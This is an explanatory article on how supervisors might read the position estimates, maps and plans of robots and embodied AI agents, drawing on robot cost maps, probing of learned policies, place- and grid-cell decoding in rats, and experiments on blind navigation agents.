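# Reading the Spatial World Models and Plans of Robots and Embodied AI Agents

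## What a supervisor would want to read from an embodied agent

Neural decoding means estimating something in the world, such as an animal's location, from activity recorded in the animal's brain. Neuroscientists have long used it on the cells that rats use to navigate. An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a physical or simulated body, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car, or a character in a simulated landscape. Many of these agents now run on trained neural networks, and researchers have begun to apply the same decoding methods to them. The practical interest is in supervision, because a person responsible for a robot would like to know how it represents its surroundings and what it is about to do.

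An agent's behaviour alone often doesn't show what it plans to do. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes an agent in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 cells where it must find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The agent sees only a small window around itself. When it walks towards food, it may be following a route it chose earlier, using its memory to decide where to go at each step, or following a simple rule of thumb. The walk can look the same in every case, and the researchers think it is very difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether such an agent plans. Yet if a predator were waiting just outside the window, an observer who knew the route could tell whether the agent was going to meet it.

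A well-designed experiment can get further. In the 1940s, the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats form a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. His evidence was how rats behaved in mazes, as *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* (Jeffery, 2024) recounts. But Tolman could choose the maze, while the supervisor of a working robot sees a single run in a place nobody set up as a test, and usually wants the answer before the run is over.

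### State, map and plan

The most basic thing to read is the agent's estimate of its own current state: where it is, which way it faces, how its limbs are placed, and whether its gripper is holding anything. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot told to find a cup, wash it and put it away. The gripper closes and misses the cup. An observer can see the miss but not its cause. The position estimate may be out of date, the grasp may not suit that cup, or the movement may have come too late. Reading the robot's internal estimates would help distinguish these causes. More urgently, it would show whether the robot has recorded the cup as held. If it has, the robot is about to go to the sink without the cup, and a supervisor who catches the mistaken estimate can stop it.

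A map records where the walls, objects and other moving things around the agent are, and what they are. Errors in it can be fatal. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At the car's speed of 45 mph, that is roughly 110 metres of road. The system tracked her all the way but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Fortune (2019), it first classified her as a vehicle and then changed the classification several times. Investigators could reconstruct this because the software attached explicit labels to the things it tracked. A person could hardly have acted on those labels in 5.6 seconds, but an automatic monitor might have,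 since a label that keeps changing on an object near the car's lane is a reason to slow down, whatever the object is.

A supervisor would also want to read the agent's plan, a represented sequence of future actions or places that influences what the agent does. A supervisor who can read the plan can veto an action before it happens. The self-driving company Waymo (2026) describes such an arrangement, in which a separate onboard system checks every trajectory that the main driving system proposes. This works only because the driving system outputs its trajectories in a form the checker can use. A purely reactive agent has no plan, so a method that appears to read one from it is giving a false result.

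### The animal precedent

The hope that such things can be read comes largely from research on animals. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported neurons in the rat hippocampus, now called place cells, that fire mainly when the animal is in one or a few particular places. Jeffery notes that a place cell fires in the same spot whichever way the rat is facing, even if landmarks are removed or the lighting changes, which suggested to O'Keefe that the cells had more to do with knowing a place than with seeing it. Grid cells, discovered in 2005 in the nearby entorhinal cortex, each fire at many points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. The even spacing appears to come from path integration, which means keeping track of position by adding up one's own movements. O'Keefe shared the 2014 Nobel Prize with May-Britt and Edvard Moser for this work, which the Nobel Assembly's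 *Press release* (2014) described as the discovery of an "inner GPS".

Jeffery describes a map in the brain as a correspondence between neural activity and the world that allows inferences about the world, such as the shortest way from A to B. Such a map need not look like a floor plan. Jeffery interprets the rodent data as showing a mosaic of fragments at different scales, which sometimes lie on top of one another and only some of which preserve distances well. There is no particular reason to expect a map in a trained network to be tidier.

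### Robots that display their maps

Many robot builders still write the map and the plan into the software themselves, so they don't need decoding to read them. Nav2 is a widely used open-source navigation system for mobile robots, and its documentation, *Navigation Concepts*, lists the parts. One part estimates where the robot is. It uses odometry, a form of path integration that adds up the robot's movements from wheel sensors and similar sources. Because the sum drifts, a positioning system corrects it against the wider map.

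The robot represents its surroundings in a cost map. Macenski, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*, trace it to the occupancy grids of the 1980s and describe it as a flat grid in which each cell holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Higher numbers mark ground that the robot should avoid if it can; 254 marks an occupied cell and 255 an unknown one. A cell is typically 5 centimetres square, so a room of 10 by 10 metres takes 40,000 numbers. To fill the grid from a laser scanner, the software treats each beam as a straight line, marks the cell where the beam ends as occupied, and marks the cells it crossed as free. It then raises the values of cells around each obstacle, by an amount that falls off exponentially with distance.

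A planner then searches the grid for the cheapest route to the goal. In one of Nav2's planners, a step of length $d$ into a cell costs

$$d\left(1 + w\,\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{cost}_{\max}}\right),$$

where "cost" is the number in the cell and $w$ is a weight that the operator sets. With $w = 2$, a cell at half the maximum cost counts as twice its real length. The route therefore bends away from walls, and anyone who wonders why it bends can do the sum. Finally a controller turns the route into motor commands, recomputing the next short stretch as the robot goes.

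A screen can display all of this. Weber AGV's *2D Goal Pose Navigation*, a course tutorial, has students add the planned route to the display by choosing "Path" from a menu and typing the name of the data channel. They add the cost map and the robot's outline in much the same way. The display also makes errors visible. Nav2's documentation mentions perception faults that fill the map with obstacles that do not exist, which an operator can fix by clearing the map. Missing a real obstacle is worse. If a laser beam passes through a glass door, the marking rule just described records the door as open floor, and an operator who sees the route running through it can foresee the collision.

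The screen shows the same grid that the planner searches, so we know the robot uses it. Operators routinely rely on this when they mark a region as a keep-out zone. The cells there become obstacles, and the next route goes around them. The route is a slightly weaker guide to what the robot will do, because the controller adjusts the robot's movements as conditions change, but it is still a forecast from the system that produces the behaviour.

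### Learned policies and their unlabelled numbers

A policy is the trained network that turns what an agent senses into actions. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, report that the best robot control methods have moved from analytical controllers to networks trained end to end, among them the vision-language-action models that take camera images and a written instruction. They write a policy as

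$$p(a_{t+1:t+k} \mid o_t, l),$$

the probability of each possible sequence of the next $k$ actions $a$, given the current observation $o_t$ and, optionally, an instruction $l$. There is no term here for a map or a route. If a policy has either, it is usually because training happened to produce it.

A policy of this bare form can react only to its current sensor readings. Many agents therefore have a recurrent memory, a list of numbers $h_t$ that the network recomputes at every step from the previous list and the new observation, as $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, o_t)$. In the original study of the foraging agent, by Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), the list has 512 entries. If the agent remembers where it last found water, that memory has to be somewhere in those numbers. But no entry is labeled "water", and the information may well be spread over hundreds of them.

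Such a network may also contain a world model, an internal representation of the surroundings and how they change. Hou and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a model that predicts future states from the present state and a proposed series of actions. Engineers can build a world model into the network, in which case they know where it is. A network may also form one during training without being designed to, and researchers would have to test whether a particular network has done so.

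Engineers can record every number in a learned policy's network at every step, which no neuroscientist can do with a rat's brain, but they don't know what the numbers mean. Waymo gives this as a reason against systems that go straight from camera pixels to steering commands, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports Waymo's complaint that competitors increasingly rely on single end-to-end systems. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but the difficulty is real. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a hybrid system whose parts pass learned numerical codes to each other. The system also keeps explicit objects and road elements so that software can check its driving as it happens. This restores part of what the classical robot had, but a check on the explicit objects will miss an error that exists only in the learned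 codes.

If an agent has no built-in explicit record, researchers can instead train a decoder, or probe, which is a separate and usually simple model that predicts a chosen quantity from the agent's internal activity. To decode position from the foraging agent's memory, a researcher records many pairs of memory state and true position, then fits a weighted sum of the 512 memory entries, plus a constant, for each of the two coordinates. This requires fitting 1,026 numbers. The researcher then tests the decoder on recordings that weren't used to fit it.

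### Present, used, predictive

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) identifies the main limitation of what follows. Researchers train a decoder on the recorded activity of an already trained network, so the decoder's success shows a correlation but leaves open what the network does with the information. Any quantity a supervisor hopes to read therefore raises three separate questions. Is the information present in the activity? Does the agent use it, so that altering it would alter the behaviour accordingly? Does it predict what the agent will do better than an outside observer could?

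It is easy to build a network that represents a quantity without using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which a network receives three numbers, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and has three internal units. The first computes $i+j$, the second $i+j+k$, and the third $k$. The output is the value of the second unit. For the input 2, 3, 4, the units hold 5, 9 and 4, and the network outputs 9. A decoder can recover $i+j$ perfectly from the first unit, but the network still outputs 9 when that unit is set to zero.

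Trained networks can also contain information that a probe can read but that their output doesn't depend on. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision network that counts shapes in an image. At each layer, they tested whether a probe could recover the total from the activity at the shapes' locations. In the final layers, the probes did so with over 90% accuracy. They then intervened on that activity, replacing it with activity from a run on an image with a different count, to see whether the network's answer depended on it. In the final layers, the replacement had no effect. In the middle layers, where the probes did poorly, it could change the answer from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 1. A supervisor relying on probe accuracy alone would have chosen the final layers and missed the middle ones, where the activity at those locations affected the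 answer.

Some of the information a probe reads affects the model's output, and some does not. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a model's activity into separate features and compared those that mattered to both a probe and the model's output with those that mattered only to the probe. Removing the shared features flipped the output substantially more often than removing an equal number of probe-only or random features. Telling the two kinds apart takes an intervention, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses about what a network uses.

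Neuroscientists face the same difficulty with less access. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* points out that a powerful decoder could classify images from recordings of the retina, though classifying images is not the retina's main purpose. In its other example, the motor cortex issues a command to move, and a copy may reach the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch and body sense, before the movement begins. A decoder there could predict the movement from activity that does not cause it.

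That would be good enough for some supervisory jobs. An alarm that reliably sounds before a robot arm swings is worth having even if it reads a copy of the command. But the copy may stop matching the command in conditions unlike those in which the engineers fitted the decoder, which is when a supervisor most wants the alarm. A copy is also no use for correcting an agent, as an operator does by painting a keep-out zone. And information that the agent does use may be little help in predicting what it will do. For example, a robot can depend on its position estimate at every step without that estimate revealing where it is going.

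Simmons-Edler and colleagues used the memory of an agent walking towards food to decode its position 50 to 100 steps ahead. This is evidence that the memory contains information about the future, which might reflect either a chosen destination or the agent's habits. An agent that tends to keep walking the same way has a fairly predictable future whether or not it represents that future. A sharper test would be to replace the activity associated with one food patch with the activity associated with another, and see whether the agent turns.

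## Decoding an animal's position from place and grid cells

In a decoding experiment, electrodes in a rat's hippocampus record spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send, while a camera tracks the rat's head. The experimenter uses one part of the session to learn how each cell's firing depends on the rat's position. For another part, the experimenter estimates the position from the spikes alone and compares the estimate with the camera's record.

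A single place cell is silent over most of the floor, so it gives little information about position. In 1993, Wilson and McNaughton reconstructed rats' paths from many place cells at once. *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction* (Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues, 1998) compared several ways of doing this on recordings from two rats. Neuroscientists still use the method that performed best.

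### Measuring each cell's firing rate

The first rat ran round a figure-of-eight track about 94 by 81 centimetres, and a tracking system recorded the position of its head 20 times a second. To map a cell, the researchers divided the number of spikes it fired while the rat was at each place by the total time the rat spent there. For example, a cell that fires 32 spikes during a total of 4 seconds at one place has a rate of 8 spikes per second, or 8 Hz. The rates for all the places form the cell's rate map. The electrodes picked up 57 cells in this rat, but 32 of them fired during sleep and were almost silent on the track, which left 25 for decoding.

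The researchers built the maps from seven minutes of running and tested the decoder on the next seven. Testing on separate data matters because a decoder does better on the data used to build its maps, as Zhang and colleagues confirmed. When an animal repeats the same run many times, experimenters can hold out one run at a time. *The dorsal and ventral hippocampus contribute differentially to spatial working memory* computed the firing rates from every trial except the one being decoded.

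### Working back from spikes to position

A rate map gives the firing to expect at each place. Decoding runs the other way, from the firing to the place, and Bayes' rule makes the conversion:

$$P(x \mid \mathbf{n}) \;\propto\; P(x)\,\prod_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)^{n_i}\,\exp\!\Big(-\tau \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i(x)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is a candidate place and $N$ is the number of cells. The experimenter counts spikes in a short window of $\tau$ seconds; $n_i$ is the count for cell $i$, and $\mathbf{n}$ is the list of all the counts. The map of cell $i$ gives its rate $f_i(x)$ at place $x$. The prior, $P(x)$, is the probability that the rat is at $x$ before looking at any spikes, which the experimenter can estimate from how long the rat spent there. The result, $P(x \mid \mathbf{n})$, is the probability that the rat is at $x$ given the counts. The sign $\propto$ means that one still has to divide by the total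 over all places to make the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula assumes that each cell's spikes follow a Poisson distribution, so they occur at random times at the rate the cell's map gives for that place. The probability of $n_i$ spikes is then $(\tau f_i(x))^{n_i} e^{-\tau f_i(x)} / n_i!$. The formula also assumes that, at any given place, the cells fire independently of one another, so their probabilities multiply. It omits the factors $\tau^{n_i}$ and $n_i!$ because they are the same for every place.

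Suppose one cell fires at 20, 8 and 2 Hz at places A, B and C, and a second cell fires at 2, 8 and 20 Hz. In a 0.25-second window, the first cell fires two spikes and the second fires one. The prior is flat, so it does not affect the position estimate.

| Place | $f_1^2 \times f_2$ | $e^{-\tau(f_1+f_2)}$ | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 0.0041 | 3.27 | 0.25 |
| B | 512 | 0.0183 | 9.38 | 0.72 |
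| C | 80 | 0.0041 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

B is much more probable than A, even though the more active cell normally fires more at A, because the exponential term accounts for spikes that did not occur. At A the first cell should fire about five spikes in a quarter of a second, but it fired only two. At B each cell should fire about two, which is close to what happened. Without the exponential term, A would have the highest probability, 0.57.

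Neither assumption is quite true, because place cells tend to fire in bursts and cells that respond to overlapping areas do not fire independently. Zhang and colleagues judged the approximations good enough for decoding, and *Mouse Visual Cortex Is Modulated by Distance Traveled* reports similar results with a look-up table in place of the Poisson formula.

The method also assumes that the experimenter knows which cell fired each spike. One electrode usually picks up several cells, so software has to sort the spikes by the shape of their waveforms, and some spikes are ambiguous. Clusterless decoders skip the sorting and relate waveform shape directly to position, so an ambiguous spike still counts as evidence for the places where spikes of that shape tend to occur. Researchers can also train a neural network to turn the recorded activity into coordinates. The network need not assume Poisson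 spikes or independent cells, but it has many more parameters to fit and can pick up peculiarities of the session that supplied its training data. Both kinds of decoder still learn from examples in which the true position is known.

### How accurate the estimates are

With one-second windows and 25 cells, the Bayesian formula's estimates of the position of Zhang's first rat were off by about 19 centimetres on average. For the second rat, with 30 cells and a smaller rectangular track, the average error was about 6 centimetres. A simpler method, which averages the centres of the active cells' preferred areas, gave errors of about 31 and 20 centimetres. It could also place the rat in the middle of the maze, where there was no track. The Bayesian formula avoids this because it calculates a probability for each place separately and the prior rules out places the rat never visits.

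Much of the first rat's error came from sudden jumps in the estimate, mostly when the rat had stopped running and its place cells had gone quiet. To reduce these jumps, the researchers multiplied each place's probability by a bell-shaped factor that falls off with distance from the previous estimate. This lowered the error to about 7 centimetres for the first rat and 4 centimetres for the second. The tracking system was accurate to about 5 centimetres, so the second rat's spikes located it about as well as the equipment did.

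Zhang and colleagues also worked out how small the average error could be for any unbiased decoder. For cells whose preferred areas are bell-shaped and spread evenly over a floor of area $A$, the limit is

$$\text{error} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{A}{N f_{\max}\,\tau}},$$

where $f_{\max}$ is the cells' average peak rate. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many cells, or a window four times as long, and a longer window blurs the position of a moving animal. To locate a rat to within 1 centimetre on a square metre of floor, with peak rates of 15 Hz and a window of 0.2 seconds, takes more than 800 cells. The size of the preferred areas does not appear in the formula. A cell with a wider area is less informative about position, but more such cells fire at once, and on a flat floor the two effects cancel. In practice, the best decoder's error was about twice the limit.

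### How grid cells combine

Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, first described grid cells, which they recorded in rats running in an enclosure two metres across. The distance between neighbouring firing points ranged from 39 to 73 centimetres across cells but hardly varied within one cell's lattice. Cells recorded at the same spot in the brain had lattices with nearly the same spacing and orientation, shifted relative to one another. Such a group is now called a grid module. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) write in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* that a rodent has only a handful of these modules.

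A grid cell fires at every point of its lattice, so its spikes do not show which of those points the rat is at. The activity of a whole module gives the rat's phase, which is its position within one repeat of the lattice. It does not show which repeat the rat is in, because the same activity recurs each time the rat moves by one spacing. *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008) showed how much the phases of several modules can convey together.

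Their simplest example is a line of numbered places and two modules with spacings of 3 and 4. The phase in each module is the remainder after dividing the place number by the spacing, so place 5 has phase 2 in the first module and phase 1 in the second. Among places 0 to 11, phase 2 in the first module matches places 2, 5, 8 and 11, and phase 1 in the second matches places 1, 5 and 9. Only place 5 matches both. The pairs of phases start repeating at place 12, so the two modules together distinguish 12 places.

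The number of distinguishable places is the least common multiple of the spacings, which is their product if they share no factors. Five modules with spacings of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 distinguish 1,007,760 places. With one cell for each phase, as in the simplified model of *Place-cell capacity and volatility with grid-like inputs*, this takes 80 cells, compared with over a million for a code with one place cell per place. Real spacings are not whole numbers and real phases are noisy, so the brain cannot use the full range. Fiete and colleagues still calculated that grid cells could cover the 100 metres to 1 kilometre over which wild rats forage, even though the largest spacings are probably no more than 10 metres.

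The same code makes it easy to keep track of movement. A step of two places adds 2 to each phase, wrapping round at the spacing, so phases 2 and 1 become 1 and 3, which is place 7. Each module can update without information from the others. This fits the idea that grid cells serve path integration, and there is evidence that animals use them for it. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment in which removing a type of receptor from the brain regions around the hippocampus disrupted grid cells and impaired the animals' path integration, but left other spatial cells intact. How the brain uses place cells is less well understood. *A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience* (Parra-Barrero, Vijayabaskaran and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers know a great deal about where these cells fire but have only a limited understanding of how the brain uses them to direct movement.

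A small misreading of a combined code like this can cause a large error. If the second module's phase for place 5 is read as 2 instead of 1, the decoded position becomes place 2. In the five-module code, a misreading in the module of spacing 13 moves the estimate by at least 77,520 places. Fiete and colleagues suggest that a brain could use the code's spare capacity to catch such errors, for instance by rejecting positions far outside the animal's range.

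The other difficulty affects decoders that take a weighted sum of the activity, like the one described earlier for the foraging agent. No weighted sum of the seven cells in the small example gives the place number. Moving from place 0 to place 4 changes only the first module's phase, from 0 to 1, and the sum would have to rise by 4. Moving from place 9 to place 1 changes the activity in exactly the same way, but the sum would have to fall by 8. A researcher who tried only this kind of decoder would greatly underestimate how much information the cells carry about position.

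### The torus

As an animal moves along a line, a module's phase cycles through its values, so its possible states form a circle. When the animal moves across a floor, the phase cycles in two directions, so the states should form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) looked for this shape in recordings of 66 to 189 grid cells from each of six modules in three rats.

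They treated the module's activity at each moment as a point in a space with one axis per cell, so a module of 149 cells gave points in 149 dimensions. They reduced these to the six dimensions that captured most of the variation, then examined the shape of the cloud of points. Their method, persistent cohomology, surrounds every point with a ball and grows the balls until they merge. Along the way, holes appear in the merged shape and later close up. Holes that last over a wide range of ball sizes reflect the shape of the data, and brief ones are probably noise. A torus is a single connected piece with two independent loops and one enclosed cavity. While the rats explored an open floor, all six modules showed this combination, with holes that lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

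The torus persisted when the rats ran on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the cells' lattices. It also appeared during sleep, when the rats had almost no sensory information about their location, in five of the six modules during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep. The cells kept their relative positions on the torus. This suggests that connections within the brain keep the activity in this form, as one leading theory of grid cells predicts.

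In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) scored the same recordings for how closely they resembled an ideal torus, and found clearly stronger evidence for some modules than for others. The resemblance generally improved with more cells, so a recording of few cells that shows no torus is weak evidence that the module lacks one. Shifting the spikes in time by 100 to 500 milliseconds destroyed the torus but had little effect on the cells' lattices, so they concluded that rhythms in the cells' firing contribute to the torus.

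Gardner and colleagues could calculate a position on the torus from the spikes alone, without using the rat's actual location. But a position on the torus is only a phase. Converting it to a place in the room requires knowing how the torus lines up with the room, and that requires the animal's true position at some point.

### When the map no longer fits

When an animal enters an unfamiliar enclosure, its place cells "remap" (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018, *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning*). Individual cells change their firing rates, and their preferred places move relative to one another and to the enclosure. A decoder that uses rate maps from the old enclosure will then estimate the animal's position incorrectly.

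Suppose the two cells in the example swap preferences in a second room, so that the first now fires at 20 Hz at C and 2 Hz at A. A rat at C might well produce five spikes from the first cell and none from the second. With the first room's maps, the formula gives a probability of 0.96 to A, at the wrong end. The experimenter couldn't detect the error from this probability, because the formula compares places assuming the maps are correct.

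Grid cells change in a more orderly way than place cells. Hafting and colleagues found that the lattices rotated by about 21 degrees on average in a new room, and that turning a landmark card by 90 degrees turned the lattices of all 24 cells they tested. Because the cells of a module keep their relations to one another, an experimenter may only have to realign the module's map in a new room, whereas place cells would need new maps. *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* describes mice running on a wheel in front of a virtual track. Their grid cells kept the torus from session to session, but its alignment with the track sometimes shifted even in trials where the experimenters had changed nothing.

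Slower changes also add up. When Zhang and colleagues built rate maps from a single three-minute block, the decoder's error tended to be larger for blocks further away in time, both earlier and later. Over the session, both rats gradually ran more slowly, and one rat's cells fired more. The areas where place cells fire also tend to shift backwards along a track by a few centimetres during several minutes of repeated running. Rebuilding the maps would help, but only if the experimenter notices that the old ones are no longer accurate.

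Having too few cells is easier to detect. With half-second windows, about 15% of the windows from Zhang's first rat contained no spikes, so the researchers reused the previous estimate. The number of usable cells also varies from day to day, so *Hippocampal Place Cell Sequences Are Impaired in a Rat Model* describes checking that each day's recording had enough place cells to decode the rat's position accurately while it ran.

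### The advantage of knowing the true position

All of this depends on the experimenter knowing the animal's true position. Experimenters use the camera's record of that position to build the rate maps and to measure decoding errors. Checking against the record is also the only sure way to tell that remapping or drift has made the maps wrong.

When a rat stops and the decoded position jumps across the maze, camera tracking shows that the estimate is wrong about where the rat is, but not why. Zhang and colleagues attributed many of these jumps to too few spikes, but thought that others might reflect real activity in the hippocampus as the rat looked around or planned its next move. Researchers who study replay, the brief reactivation of a route while the animal is not running it, apply the same formula to windows of about 10 milliseconds. They cannot check the decoded route against the rat's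 true position, so they test whether it is more orderly than routes decoded from shuffled data.

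## Decoding position and maps from the memory of navigation agents

A researcher who trains an agent in a simulator knows its exact position at every step, much as a neuroscientist with a tracking camera knows a rat's. The researcher also has the complete floor plan, so a decoder can be trained to produce a map as well as a location. The researcher can also choose what the agent senses. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network with no built-in map would form one simply by learning to navigate. They removed almost all the sensory information a navigator might rely on.

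### Navigating without sight or touch

The agents moved through virtual copies of real houses, built from 3D scans. Each agent was a cylinder 1.5 metres tall and 20 centimetres across that could step forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop. It had to reach a point given relative to its start, such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west, in an unfamiliar house. It sensed only its own movement and had no camera or sense of touch. The simulator added up its movements without error, so the agent always received its position and heading relative to the start.

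The agent receives its current position as an input, so finding that position in its memory would mean little. But it never senses the walls directly, and information about them or the route it has taken has to come from what the network retains as the agent moves. The memory is that of an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, and consists of 3,072 numbers. Wijmans and colleagues trained the network over about 2 billion steps by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to collect more reward. They rewarded the agent for getting closer to the target and reaching it, and no part of the training involved maps.

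In 1,008 test runs, the agents stopped within 20 centimetres of the target 95.1% of the time. To measure how direct their paths were, the researchers used

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i\,\frac{d_i}{\max(d_i,\,l_i)},$$

where $S_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeded and 0 if it failed, $d_i$ is the length of the shortest route and $l_i$ is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that walks 16 metres when 10 would have done scores 62.5% for that run. The blind agents averaged 62.9%. An agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to visible surfaces, succeeded about as often but scored 83%. A simple program that heads straight for the target and follows any wall it hits scored only 46%, even with an oracle to tell it whether to turn left or right.

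The blind agents depended heavily on memory. They almost always failed with a memory rebuilt from only the latest observation. Their performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

The memory also recorded collisions. The agents had no bump sensor, but an agent that moves less than usual on a forward step has probably hit something. A linear decoder reading the memory was 98% accurate at telling whether the last action had caused a collision, where guessing would be 50% accurate. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. This code is unusually compact, though the network can easily detect collisions by comparing its last action with the movement that followed.

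### Moving a memory into a second agent

In a 1973 experiment by the psychologist Emil Menzel, a person carried a chimpanzee around an enclosure and showed it where food was hidden. Once released, the chimpanzee took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's steps. Wijmans and colleagues devised a version for neural networks. One blind agent travels from a start to a target. The researchers then copy its final memory into a second blind agent, which gets the same start and target. The second agent has the same architecture but is trained separately to navigate with memories copied into it this way.

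With a transplanted memory, the second agent's efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first. Second agents that started with an empty memory scored about 13 points lower than those with a transplanted one. They still did much better than the first agent, possibly in part because the researchers had to leave out the runs in which the first agent failed. Memories from an untrained network that the researchers had moved along the same paths worked no better than empty ones. About 13 points is therefore a better estimate of the trained memory's contribution than the full gain over the first agent.

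The transplant worked equally well when the second agent went from the target back to the start, so the memory is more than a list of moves to repeat. The second agent also departed from the first one's path rather than just following it with the loops cut out. In runs where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point the first had visited, and 0.55 metres on the way back. It sometimes cut across a room where the first agent had followed the walls.

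For a supervisor, the transplant is in one way a better test than a decoder, because the information in the memory has to be good enough to navigate by. The experiment with shortened memories shows that the first agent needed its memory to reach the target, but it may have used only part of the information that the second agent learned to extract.

### Drawing a floor plan from memory

The researchers also trained a decoder to draw the map. Its layers turn the 3,072 numbers from the end of a run into a 96 by 96 grid, with each cell marked as open floor or not. The decoder only has to fill in cells within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They tested it on 5,000 runs in houses not used to train either the agent or the decoder.

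They scored each map by its overlap with the true floor plan, calculated as the area common to both divided by the area covered by either. The average overlap was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for decoders trained on the memory of an untrained network. This measure is strict, because a map can get about half of the open floor right and still score this low. For example, two regions of 100 cells each that share 49 cells have an overlap of 49/151, or 32.5%.

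Some of the map comes from the decoder rather than the agent's memory. When an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder often drew a second, parallel wall that the agent had never touched, as if the agent had been in a corridor. The decoder had learned from other houses that walls tend to come in pairs, and Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that predicting unseen space requires this kind of knowledge as well as the agent's memory. Unlike a conventional robot's cost map, the decoded map does not mark unknown cells. A supervisor looking at a wall on the map therefore could not tell whether the agent had bumped into it or the decoder had filled it in, and the agent might try to walk through it.

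### Detours that drop out of memory

An agent that cannot see walls makes many detours, which are stretches of path that roughly form a loop. Wijmans and colleagues labelled 216 runs by hand and found at least one detour in 62% of them. The average detour took 101 steps.

To find out how much of the route the memory keeps, the researchers trained decoders to estimate from the current memory where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. At 100 steps back, the error was about 1 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given the memory from a different run. The decoders did worse on positions along a detour, and when the researchers used a decoder to draw the whole route, its confidence dropped there too. This is probably because training rewarded only progress to the target, and a record of the way into and out of a dead end would have helped little with that.

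This makes the memory a poor substitute for a log. Suppose a hospital robot enters the wrong ward, finds no way through, backs out and completes its delivery. A route decoded from its memory at the end might leave out the ward, and an investigator who relied on that route would wrongly conclude that the robot had never been there. Saving the memory at every step would help, because the ward is more likely to be decodable while the robot is still in it.

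Decoding the agent's future had a similar weakness. The decoders did better than chance ten steps ahead, but further ahead they made large errors when the agent was about to turn back. Wijmans and colleagues point out that an agent trained to arrive quickly would not take a path it knew led to a dead end. So the memory could not have contained the turn, and a supervisor reading the memory would have had no warning either.

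### The missing map in sighted agents

Most robots that a supervisor might want to read can see. When Wijmans and colleagues trained the same kind of map decoder on an agent with a depth camera, the decoded map's overlap with the true floor plan was 40.1%, slightly worse than the 42.9% they got from an untrained network. The trained agent did better on balanced accuracy, the average of the decoder's accuracy on open cells and on blocked ones, with 61.8% against 53.1%.

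The two measures can disagree because overlap rewards a decoder for marking too much floor as open. If 43% of the cells are open, a decoder that marks every cell as open gets an overlap of 43% without using the memory at all. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. Balanced accuracy is probably the better guide, and it suggests training added some map information, though not much. Wijmans and colleagues concluded that the evidence was not convincing either way. The transplant could not settle the question because sighted agents already take nearly the shortest path, so a second agent has little room to improve on it.

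They conjecture that a network learns to build a map only when the task has no easier solution. An agent that can see the doorway can walk towards it without remembering the room. This fits one of their experiments, in which blind agents trained in a single house with fixed coordinates memorised its shortest routes, never took up wall-following, and failed every test in a new house. They also suggest that sighted agents may keep something sparser than a floor plan, such as a record of which places connect, and get the details from the camera. A decoder trained to draw floor plans could miss this sparser record.

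*What Do Navigation Agents Learn About Their Environment?* (2022) had already introduced a system for examining what sighted agents represent while they navigate to a point or look for an object. Later work mostly supports the conjecture, with qualifications. *Learning with a Mole* (Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea behind the conjecture into a training method. A sighted agent builds a representation of the scene, and blind auxiliary agents have to navigate using only that representation. This pushes the sighted agent to store what they need. Engineers who want a readable map in a sighted robot could try something similar, though they would have to change how they train it.

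Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, studied a physical robot with a colour camera and a range scan over 262 real runs. They decoded a map of the surrounding 3 by 3 metres from its recurrent memory, both in simulation and on the real robot. So a sighted agent's memory can contain a map, at least of its immediate surroundings. This is weaker evidence of a lasting map than a decoded floor plan of rooms the robot has left would be, because much of such a small area is likely to be in view or to have been in view a moment before. When they erased the memory every three seconds, success fell from 100% to 75%. The robot therefore uses its memory but can often manage without much of it, whereas a blind agent with no past observations almost always fails.

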